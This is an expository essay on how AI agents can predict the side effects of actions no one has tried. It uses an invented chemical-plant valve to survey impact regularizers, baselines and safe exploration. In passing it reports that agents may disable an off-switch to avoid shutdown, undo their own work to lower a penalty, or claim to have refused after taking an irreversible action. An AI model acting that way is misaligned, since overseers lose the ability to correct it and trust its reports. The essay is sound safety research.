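# Predicting the effects of untried high-impact actions in order to avoid side effects

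## The problem of judging an action before anyone has tried it

Side-effect avoidance is the part of AI safety research that tries to keep an automated system from damaging things not mentioned in its task. The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designers reward the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. The designers can add a penalty for broken vases, but they cannot list everything else in the room that the robot might break.

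Most proposed remedies require the system to predict what an action would change before taking it. For familiar actions, this is fairly ordinary statistics. But there is usually no record of the actions that could do the most damage, because the people who run dangerous equipment take care not to perform them.

The problem has become more pressing now that language models act on their users' behalf. A reader can discard a chatbot's wrong answer, but *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that the consequences of a deleted record, a sent message or a completed payment may persist whatever the agent does next. *AgentAbstain* (2026), an evaluation of whether such agents refrain from acting when they should, describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

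### Terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the *agent*, learns to act by collecting rewards. At each step, the agent faces a *state*, which is the current situation, and chooses an *action* using a rule called its *policy*. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. In the standard formulation, which Murphy (2025) gives in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent's goal is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

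A reward scores a single step, so it cannot by itself warn of trouble that comes later. The *Q-function* can. It gives the expected total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a specified policy $\pi$:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\text{then follow }\pi\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Most of the work is in computing the expectation, which requires the agent to forecast every state that might follow.

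The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) includes it in the formal set-up so that every other action can be compared with it. But doing nothing can be harmful too. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where inaction would likely end in a crash.

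A *side effect* is a change an agent makes to the world that is not part of its stated task. Some side effects are welcome. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) classifies the unwelcome ones by seven properties, including severity, frequency and reversibility. Reversibility distinguishes a marked wall, which someone can repaint, from a broken vase. A *high-impact action* greatly changes what can be achieved afterwards, often irreversibly. Turner and colleagues describe a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers wrote the reward badly. Even if the designers correct the reward immediately, the equipment will still be broken. This is why researchers want to foresee the harm, and why methods such as impact regularizers, which subtract from the reward in proportion to how much an action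 changes things, depend so heavily on prediction.

### A relief valve with an empty column

In an invented example, an agent controls a relief valve, which lets pressure out of a vessel in a chemical plant. The agent can leave the valve closed (its no-op), open it to 20%, or open it fully. It learns from a log of 1,000 shifts in which human operators chose the valve setting. Each shift has a loss from 0 (no damage) to 100 (the worst damage).

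| Valve setting | Shifts in the log | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 700 | 2 |
| Open to 20% | 300 | 4 |
| Fully open | 0 | no record |

Now suppose the pressure is climbing and the agent is considering full opening. This might empty the vessel safely into a catch tank, or it might overflow the tank and spill hot chemicals outside the plant. The agent has to predict which would happen before trying it.

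Statisticians frame such questions with *potential outcomes*, the results that each available action would have had. Every shift has three: the loss with the valve closed, $Y(\text{closed})$, the loss with it 20% open, $Y(20\%)$, and the loss with it fully open, $Y(\text{full})$. The effect of full opening on a shift is $Y(\text{full})-Y(\text{closed})$. It is defined by comparison with another action because, as Holland (1986) insisted in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause.

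Only one potential outcome per shift happens, so nobody can observe the difference. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, and *Causal Inference* (2017), a review of the field, therefore treats causal inference as a missing-data problem. In those terms, the valve log is a table with 1,000 rows and three columns. Of its 3,000 cells, 1,000 hold a number: 700 in the "closed" column, 300 in the "20%" column and none in the "full" column. For the current shift, all three cells are still blank.

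Holland described two ways round the problem. The statistical one estimates averages rather than individual outcomes, using some shifts to learn about the closed valve and others to learn about the valve at 20%. The scientific one assumes that the thing under study behaves the same from one moment to the next. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on is sure it would otherwise have stayed off, and is usually right unless the lamp had been flickering by itself. Holland acknowledged that both approaches rest on assumptions nobody can test. A more basic obstacle for the valve is that both require someone to have performed the action at least once, and nobody has.

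### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches these levels to the everyday activities of seeing, doing and imagining. The example of opening the valve to 20% shows how much the levels differ.

Seeing asks what loss followed in the shifts when operators opened the valve to 20%. The answer is in the log: 4 on average.

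To predict the effect of doing, we estimate the loss that would follow if the agent opened the valve to 20% now. That loss may not be 4, and the higher loss in the table, 4 compared with 2, doesn't show that opening the valve does harm. Suppose the operators opened it only when the pressure was dangerously high, and that leaving it closed on those shifts would have led to a loss of 10. Then opening it reduced the loss by 6 points a shift, even though the log pairs it with the higher losses.

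Imagining means asking how a particular past case would have gone under a different action. For example, if the valve stayed closed on a past shift and the loss was 9, would the loss have been lower with the valve 20% open? Accident investigators ask this kind of question. An agent about to act needs the answer to the "doing" question instead.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level almost never settle questions at a higher one, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost never". For example, a plant where operators respond to high pressure and a plant where the 20% opening itself does damage could produce identical valve logs, and logging another 10,000 shifts of the same kind would not help us tell them apart. Outside knowledge about how the plant works, or an experiment, can help us do so.

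Full opening is even harder to judge, because we cannot answer even the "seeing" question from the log. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) examines the general problem of predicting how a new policy would perform, using data collected under an old policy that never took some of the new one's actions. The usual methods assume *overlap*, which excludes such cases. A model fitted to the data will still produce a number for the missing action, but that number is valid only if the model extrapolates accurately to cases outside the data, an assumption Khan and colleagues call "strong and unverifiable".

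To fill every column of the log, the operators would have had to open the valve fully on some shifts just to see what happened. When the stakes are high, such a test can be unethical or too expensive. Careful operation therefore leaves the log blank where the agent most needs data. The missing data may be weak evidence that the operators thought fully opening the valve was dangerous, but it is equally consistent with their never having needed to do it.

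### Degrees of "untried"

Here, an action is untried if the data the agent learns from contain no instance of it in the current situation. This definition covers several quite different cases.

Other people may have already taken the action, in which case evidence about its effects exists but the agent doesn't have it. For example, operators at a second plant with the same vessel and valve may have opened the valve fully a dozen times. Amodei and colleagues ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. It takes very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer.

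Or the record may come only from other situations. The builders may have opened this valve fully on the day they installed it, when the vessel held cold water. How useful that test is depends on how closely hot chemicals under pressure resemble cold water. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this as an assumption called local generalization, which holds that an agent can transfer knowledge between similar states, but less reliably as the states grow less similar. Even a small change of setting can cause trouble. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that locked into the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Vacuuming had been thoroughly tried, but not in a room with someone lying on the floor. Worse, a learned system may fail to detect that its situation is unfamiliar.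 Amodei and colleagues mention speech recognizers trained on clean recordings that perform badly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident.

Finally, the action may be one that nobody has ever tried, because the vessel's design or the reaction inside it is new. There is then no record to look up or to transfer from another case, so any forecast has to come from knowledge of the parts, such as how fast a gas escapes through an opening of a given size.

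The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. Plaut and colleagues observe that an agent in the real world will likely never meet exactly the same state twice, so strictly speaking every action is a little untried. The practical questions are how much an action differs from the nearest recorded case and whether anyone knows how to measure that difference.

### Wrong about what will happen, or wrong about whether it is bad

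An agent can misjudge full opening in two ways. If it expects the catch tank to hold and the tank overflows, it has made a *prediction error*. If it foresees the overflow but counts it as harmless, it has made a *value error*.

An agent can easily know what an action does without knowing whether the effect is bad. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that a robot may observe the scratch it has made on a wall without being aware that the scratch is undesirable. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose agent is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The agent picks a reaction that yields little waste, most of it toxic, over one that yields more waste, all of it harmless. Even perfect forecasts of mass would not improve the outcome, because the penalty ignores toxicity.

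Researchers disagree about which of these errors count as "side effects". Lindner and colleagues include only effects that would remain even if an oracle found the best possible policy for the given reward, so the term covers only faults in the reward itself. Saisubramanian and colleagues also include harm caused by ignorance. They cite self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the street. The cars were right to avoid hitting obstacles, but they didn't know that edging forward would startle the birds into moving. The broader definition is more useful for untried actions, because even a flawless reward function does little to help an agent that is wrong about where the hot chemicals will go.

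Errors in prediction and errors in valuation need different remedies. Physics, cautious tests and records from other plants can correct a prediction. Correcting a valuation takes information about what people care about, and people may not agree. *Be Considerate* (2021) points out that an effect that is positive for one party may be negative for another. A Q-value combines prediction and valuation in one number, so if the agent's estimate for full opening is too high, we can't tell from the number alone whether the agent overestimated the catch tank or gave the spill too little weight.

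### The circle

The only sure way to find out what fully opening the valve would do now is to open it fully. If the result is bad, the agent will already have caused the damage to the plant that the prediction was supposed to prevent.

Reinforcement learning agents learn by *exploration*, which means taking actions that do not look best in order to see what happens. According to Amodei and colleagues, common exploration methods either choose actions at random or treat unexplored actions optimistically, and make no attempt to avoid danger. In a video game, the result is a few lost points. Plaut and colleagues observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. They object that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later.

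A puzzle called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. An agent must choose between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a good result, because any rule that chooses well would choose badly if the two outcomes were swapped. Avoiding unfamiliar actions is not enough either, since an untried action may be the one that leads to high reward. Fully opening a valve, for example, might cause a spill, or it might be the only way to stop a vessel from bursting.

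Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents whose performance eventually approaches the best achievable from wherever they then stand, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because an action it has neglected might be the best. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could not destroy itself.

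If an agent is judged "from wherever it then stands", whatever it does after falling into a trap counts as optimal, because all its actions are equally bad. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already noted that an agent must explore every trap to meet this standard, in case one of them contains hidden treasure.

The theorem applies to agents that initially rule out no environment and aim to do well in every possible one. An agent with more modest aims or some help can avoid its conclusion. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and defers to the mentor less often as it learns. Plaut and colleagues also rely on a mentor and assume that similar states call for similar behavior. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain when the agent's input looks too unfamiliar. Abstaining helps only where doing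 nothing is safe, which it may not be if, for example, pressure is rising in a vessel whose valve is closed.

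## Impact regularizers and the predictions they need

Impact regularizers, which charge the agent for changing things, usually take a form that Lindner and colleagues write as

$$R(s_t)=R_{\text{spec}}(s_t)-\lambda\, d(s_t,b_t)$$

Here $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designers wrote, and $b_t$ is the *baseline*, the state the agent's result is compared with. The *deviation measure* $d$ gives the distance between the two, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. For the valve agent, $s_t$ might be the plant after full opening and $b_t$ the plant with the valve left closed. Only one of these can happen, and neither has happened when the agent chooses, so it has to forecast both.

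### Relative reachability

Some earlier methods checked only whether the agent could still return to its starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, object that this check ignores the size of the damage. The starting state is unreachable whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. An agent that has to crack eggs for an omelette has already lost the whole reward for reversibility, so that reward gives it no reason to avoid other damage.

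Their alternative measures how much the agent has put out of reach. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. The relative reachability penalty averages the losses over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;b_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(b_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

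With $\gamma_r=0.99$, a state ten steps from the baseline has reachability 0.90. If the agent's action puts it twenty steps away, its reachability falls to 0.82, which adds 0.09 to the sum. If the action makes it unreachable, this adds 0.90.

To compute this, the agent needs to know where its action leads, where the baseline leads, and how far every other state is from each of them. In the experiments, it learns these distances from its own moves and treats two states as unreachable from each other until it has seen a connection. If full opening is untried and leads to a new state, almost nothing counts as reachable from that state, so the action gets nearly the largest possible penalty. But if the baseline state is the new one, the agent appears to have had almost nothing to lose, and the penalty nearly disappears.

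### Attainable utility preservation

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the ability to reach states with the ability to earn rewards. The designer supplies a set of *auxiliary* reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$, which stand for other things somebody might want done. Each has its own Q-function. The penalty adds up how much an action $a$ changes these Q-values compared with the no-op $\varnothing$:

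$$P(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Dividing by a scale $C(s)$, commonly $\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, keeps the units of the auxiliary rewards from mattering. At each step the agent then earns the task reward less the weighted penalty:

$$R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{C(s)}\,P(s,a)$$

The auxiliary rewards can be random numbers. Broken equipment makes most goals harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers intended. In one small environment, five random reward functions were enough.

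Because of the absolute value, AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalized only losses, an agent could avoid being switched off, and so gain the ability to do almost anything, without penalty.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, put this idea on firmer ground. They imagine an agent that doesn't yet know its true reward function and has a fixed probability $p$ of learning it at each step. Until then, the agent does best by maximizing

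$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_R[R(s)]+p\,\mathbb{E}_R[V^*_R(s)]$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. The second term is the average value the agent could still attain once it learned what the designers wanted. Both averages run over possible reward functions. The rules by which actions lead to new states are fixed, and the method for finding the best policy takes them as given. In the terms of the previous section, the theory covers value errors and leaves out prediction errors.

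### The future-task reward

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason side effects matter: somebody may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. A robot that has broken the vase can't be asked to put flowers in it. Their agent therefore earns extra reward for remaining able to complete a future task, drawn at random, that consists of reaching some goal state $g_i$:

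$$B=\beta D\;\mathbb{E}_{i}\left[\gamma^{\max(n_i,\,n'_i)}\right]$$

The average is over the possible tasks $i$. The agent needs $n_i$ steps to reach the goal of task $i$ from its current state, and would need $n'_i$ steps from the state that a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing, would have reached by now. $D$ is 1 when the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before that, and $\beta$ sets the importance of the future.

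The maximum in the exponent removes the agent's incentive to interfere. If the baseline policy would leave a goal ten steps away, the agent gains nothing by bringing it within five. It also gains nothing by keeping a goal reachable that the baseline policy would have made unreachable. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the incentives are the same as under relative reachability. The method also needs much the same information, namely the distance to each goal from both the agent's own state and a state it may never have visited.

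### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It requires no forecast of what would have happened otherwise, but it penalizes the agent for every change, even the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a grid-based sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the starting state can't be restored. Agents using relative reachability or AUP with this baseline took the dish off the belt. A valve agent with this baseline would have a reason to vent the vessel whenever the pressure rose, whatever the cause.

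The *inaction* baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. With this baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone, but it may undo its own work, which is called *offsetting*. Suppose that a vase is on the belt and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent can collect its reward and then reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

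The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each action is penalized once, when the agent takes it, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to offset the action's effects later. Using this baseline requires predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing in each state it reaches.

For any of the inaction baselines, the no-op itself may be untried. The valve log contains 700 shifts with the valve closed, but if the operators always opened it when the pressure was high, the log has no record of what happens when it stays closed at high pressure. Even when the agent knows what would happen if it did nothing, that outcome can distort the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if doing nothing would crash a car, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in it. Similarly, if the vessel would burst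 with the valve closed, a chemical spill might not look much worse than the baseline.

### Delayed effects and the open door

Stepwise comparison can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still unbroken one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing.

Q-values include future rewards, but a penalty based on them can still miss a large effect. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be switched off unless it disables a switch within two steps. One auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step the agent stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now has a Q-value of 250. Doing nothing now has a Q-value of 249, because the calculation assumes that the agent will disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the real difference between staying on and being off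 is 250.

The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*. The agent uses a model of the environment to simulate taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps. It also simulates doing nothing from the start, and compares the two simulations. The switched-off agent now appears in only one of them, so the penalty rises.

Rollouts still fail in an example from Krakovna and colleagues. An agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the rollout correctly predicts the broken vase and the agent is penalized, but it has to open the door anyway. Once it is outside, the stepwise baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing from the effort of closing the door. It walks off and the vase breaks.

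The inaction baseline that runs from the start handles this case correctly because the vase is intact in that baseline. Krakovna and colleagues recommend it for this reason and propose preventing bad offsetting through the task reward, by rewarding the agent for every state in which the task remains done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh real side effects, that many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal graph to separate the consequences of the task, which the agent should leave in place, from the by-products it should clean up. For the valve, someone would have to know that graph before the valve is fully opened for the first time.

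Lindner and colleagues also criticize inaction rollouts, in which the agent takes one action and then does nothing. An agent that jumps, for example, can't prepare to land. A sensible operator might open the relief valve fully for thirty seconds and then close it. An inaction rollout leaves the valve open, so it predicts a much larger spill than the operator would cause.

The forecasts required come to this:

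| Method | For the action | For the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | The resulting state, and its distance to every other state | The same for the baseline state |
| AUP | The most reward attainable afterwards, for each auxiliary reward | The same after the no-op |
| Future-task reward | The distance to the goal of each possible future task | The same from where the baseline policy would have led |
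| Any of these with rollouts | Every state that follows if the agent acts and then does nothing | Every state that follows if it does nothing throughout |

The log contains no middle-column data for full opening. Rollouts make this gap larger because the agent has to predict a whole series of states that nobody has seen.

### Where the published numbers came from

The experiments that support these methods got their forecasts either from a perfect model or from agents that had tried nearly everything.

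Many tests of impact regularizers use *gridworlds*, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. The best known comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). A box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest path pushes it into a corner, where the agent can never get it out. A slightly longer path avoids this by pushing the box sideways. Turner and colleagues used this board and four others, with episodes of at most 20 steps. Their agent learned 30 random auxiliary Q-functions by choosing its moves at random for the first 4,000 of 6,000 episodes. For the remaining 2,000, it made a random move a fifth of the time and otherwise took the action that looked best. The researchers scored the agent only at the end of training, by which time it must have pushed the box into the corner many times.

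AUP achieved the best possible outcome on all five boards when the agent could also plan. Relative reachability failed the off-switch board and the board that tests for offsetting. But the planning agents had perfect models of the board and looked nine steps ahead, and the AUP planners took their auxiliary Q-values from the agent that had explored. Without planning, AUP failed the off-switch board for the reason given above. Turner and colleagues also proved that the AUP values converge to the correct ones, but the proof makes the standard assumption of unlimited exploration, so it doesn't cover actions the agent never takes.

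Other experiments had similar help. Krakovna and colleagues started their agent with fully random moves, reduced the randomness to zero over 9,000 episodes, and used a perfect model to find out what each no-op would have done. In their work on future tasks, the agent learned the effects of the no-op from experience over 50,000 episodes, or a million in some environments. Where it hadn't yet tried the no-op, it assumed that nothing would change. This worked about as well on their boards as using the exact effects, but the assumption would be a bad one for a vessel whose pressure is rising. In their 2022 study, Turner and colleagues calculated the auxiliary Q-values by policy iteration, which uses a complete description of how the environment behaves.

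Nobody can explore a large environment so thoroughly. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a harder test built from Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, and it is surrounded by fragile green patterns that do not affect its reward. A careless move can set off changes that spread far, and in some levels "spawners" create new cells at random.

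Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained an AUP agent there in three stages:

- For 100,000 steps the agent moved at random. The researchers used the images it collected to train an encoder, a network that boiled each image down to a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward.
- For the next 1 million steps the agent learned the Q-function for this auxiliary reward.
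- For the remaining 3.9 million steps it learned the actual task with the AUP penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

They compared it with an agent trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without any penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy: build patterns | 27.8% | Higher than PPO's |
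| prune-still-easy: remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| append-still: build among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| append-spawn: build with random spawners | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

This is strong evidence that AUP can work well beyond toy boards, particularly since append-spawn has the least predictable dynamics of the four tasks. A cruder penalty on any change from the starting state did better than AUP on side effects in two of the tasks without spawners, but on append-spawn it usually left the agent unable to earn any reward. However, this evidence is about what agents do after training. The AUP agent had no impact penalty for the first 1.1 million steps, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AUP "can still make expensive mistakes during training". They also tested the agents in the same environments used for training.

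The same experiments give some hints about what happens when the forecasts are poor. When the encoder produced more than one number, the auxiliary Q-function was harder to learn, and side effects generally increased. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one also gave poor results, although more had been better on the small boards. Krakovna and colleagues report a cleaner comparison. Their agent never pushed the box into the corner when it had exact values for future tasks, but it did so 0.22 times per episode when a neural network estimated them, even though the network was estimating the effects of moves the agent had practised for 50,000 episodes.

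Setting the weight $\lambda$ also took experience. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of true performance, which counted the side effects. Lowering the weight step by step until the agent does something useful can still be risky. Lindner and colleagues point out that the useful range can be narrow, so a single step may take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm.

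### Side effects and safe exploration

Researchers who study side effects know that their agents do damage while learning, but they treat that damage as a separate problem, *safe exploration*. Krakovna and colleagues describe safe exploration as the learning problem of avoiding harmful actions during training, and avoiding side effects as the reward-design problem of removing the incentive for harmful actions. Turner and colleagues likewise focus on the consequences of the optimal policy.

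The split makes sense because an agent that explores with perfect caution can still end up with a harmful policy if its reward doesn't account for vases, and an agent with an excellent reward can break a vase before it learns that vases break. Krakovna and colleagues call each set of methods an incomplete solution to the other's problem and say the two can be combined.

However, combining AUP with safe exploration causes a problem for untried high-impact actions. AUP needs accurate Q-values for full opening, and in the experiments the agent got accurate Q-values by trying things. A safe exploration method that works will stop the agent from opening the valve fully, so the agent won't learn the values AUP needs to compute the penalty for doing so. The penalty will then be based on a guess, which researchers in neither field have taken responsibility for.

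Simulated agents can afford random exploration because the board resets after every episode. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured what happens to robots in simulation when nobody resets them. If the chance of an irreversible failure at step $\tau$ is $\varepsilon_\tau$, the chance of having avoided one for $t$ steps is

$$\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1}(1-\varepsilon_\tau)$$

If agents had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at each step, 37% of them would get through 1,000 steps, and about one in 22,000 would get through 10,000. The SafeLife agent took 100,000 random steps before it learned anything about impact.

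Shaik and Venkataraman's benchmark has a setting that makes mistakes harder to undo while leaving the best route to the goal open. In one task, a robot arm moves objects around a table. As the targets were moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with an object irretrievably on the floor rose from 10% to 95%. When they put a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table just as often, but the share of irrecoverable runs stayed at zero. It also stayed at zero for agents that were reset after each episode. In a navigation task with a trap, methods designed for safe learning got stuck along with the rest. One learner with a world model, MoReFree, eventually found a route past the trap and used it without failure, but a designer who looked only at its final policy would not see that it had fallen into the trap while exploring.

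Undoing mistakes does not solve the problem either. *Learning to Undo* (2025) combines an estimate of reversibility with a rollback operation, and reports over 99% fewer catastrophic failures and illegal actions in two benchmark environments. The rollback was the critical part in its tests, but a plant cannot roll back chemicals that have soaked into the ground. Shaik and Venkataraman included this method in their comparison, and it too ended up in the trap as mistakes became harder to reverse.

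### Learning the penalty from a log

If trying the action is too dangerous, the agent could instead learn the auxiliary Q-functions from recorded data. *Offline* reinforcement learning does this for ordinary task rewards, using a fixed dataset that the agent can't add to. Murphy notes that the agent then doesn't know the consequences of actions missing from the data and can't test its predictions by trying them. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central danger of this approach is having to estimate the values of such actions.

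No published impact regularizer appears to learn its penalty from logged data alone. Two papers come close. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace AUP's Q-functions with arbitrary scores and adjust $\lambda$ during use, but the adjustment depends on observing losses as they occur. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that agents trained on logs may behave well without having seen any failures, which is encouraging for plants that have never had a spill, but those agents have no impact penalty. According to the same study, they can also pick up biases in the data that a different reward doesn't easily correct. That would be a problem for AUP, which relies on different rewards producing different values.

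The valve is an example of what could go wrong. Suppose the agent's designers choose three auxiliary rewards: being able to run the next batch, having room in the catch tank, and having clean ground outside the plant. The agent estimates their Q-values from the log. It has no data for full opening, so it extrapolates in a straight line from the values for the closed valve and the valve at 20%.

| Auxiliary reward | Closed | 20% open | Fully open, estimated | Fully open, true |
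|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next batch | 10 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Room in the catch tank | 8 | 7.92 | 7.6 | 1 |
| Clean ground outside | 6 | 5.98 | 5.9 | 0 |

At 20% the tank copes easily, and nothing in the data suggests that it would overflow at some larger opening. The scale is the sum of the values for the closed valve, $10+8+6=24$. With the gridworld weight of 0.67, the true penalty for full opening is

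$$0.67\times\frac{|1-10|+|1-8|+|0-6|}{24}=0.67\times\frac{22}{24}\approx 0.61$$

and the estimated penalty is

$$0.67\times\frac{|9.5-10|+|7.6-8|+|5.9-6|}{24}=0.67\times\frac{1}{24}\approx 0.03$$

Suppose fully opening the valve earns a task reward of 0.3, because it restarts production sooner, and leaving it closed earns nothing. With the true values, fully opening the valve scores $0.3-0.61=-0.31$, so the agent leaves it closed. With the estimated values, it scores $0.3-0.03=0.27$, so the agent opens the valve and the tank overflows.

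The two calculations use the same reward, baseline and formula, and differ only in the forecast. The designers had even included clean ground among the auxiliary rewards.

Such errors are likely when a model has been fitted to mild actions, because it will tend to predict mild results for an action it places near them. AUP's penalty is small whenever the predicted result is close to that of the no-op, so an untried action can look safe because the agent has no data on it. In this example, a weight above 7.2 would have kept the valve closed, but the designers could choose that figure only if they knew how wrong the estimate was. A weight of 7.2 would also give a penalty of 0.72 to any action that lowered the auxiliary values by a tenth, which is more than twice the task's reward. In the gridworlds, agents with a weight above 1 never completed a task that ended on reaching the goal.

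The designers could instead have the agent assume the worst and set all three values to zero for any action missing from the log. The penalty for full opening would then be 0.67, and the agent would never choose it, even when it was the only way to save the vessel. The agent would also reject every harmless action that nobody had recorded.

### When better prediction makes everything look impactful

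The valve example suggests that a better forecast would solve the problem, but Lindner and colleagues argue that it could also create a new one. Many real environments are chaotic, meaning that a tiny disturbance can grow until the whole state is different. An agent that could trace every consequence would find that walking across a room eventually changes the weather. Nearly every action would then have an enormous impact compared with the baseline of standing still. A large weight on the impact penalty would keep the agent from doing anything, while a weight small enough to let it move might leave the penalty unable to distinguish different weather from a hurricane that the agent had caused.

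They don't recommend making the agent worse at prediction, because it needs foresight to avoid harm. Describing the world in coarser terms helps somewhat, but coarse features can also be chaotic, and a capable agent may develop finer ones on its own.

They favour a reply from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who argue for comparing probabilities rather than single courses of events. The weather will turn out differently depending on whether the agent walks or stands still, but the chance of rain next month is the same in both cases. So the agent should average over all the disturbances it doesn't control and check whether its action changes the resulting distribution. Opening the valve to 20% would alter the path of every wisp of vapour but barely change the probability of contaminated ground. Opening it fully might raise that probability from 1% to 60%.

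In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact regularizer that worked this way, but there was a precedent in testing. To score side effects in SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley run the board for 1,000 more steps after the agent finishes. They do the same for a copy of the board on which the agent never acted, and compare how often each kind of cell occupies each position. On boards without random elements, the difference between two runs without the agent is exactly zero. On boards with spawners, which generate cells at random, the difference is roughly 10% of the average number of those cells and shrinks as the sample grows, so chaos doesn't necessarily prevent side effects from being measured.

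The results on append-spawn also count against the strongest version of the objection. The environment was full of random change, and AUP compared only single Q-values, yet the agent still completed its task. This coarseness may have helped, since a single number per image can't reflect every displaced cell. An agent that predicted effects in much more detail might do worse, but nobody has tested one.

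Comparing probabilities, however, requires a more detailed forecast. SafeLife can supply both distributions because anyone can copy the program and run it again. The valve agent would need to know the probability of every outcome that full opening might produce, but its log contains no outcomes of full opening.

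## Estimating from other actions' data, and why overlap matters

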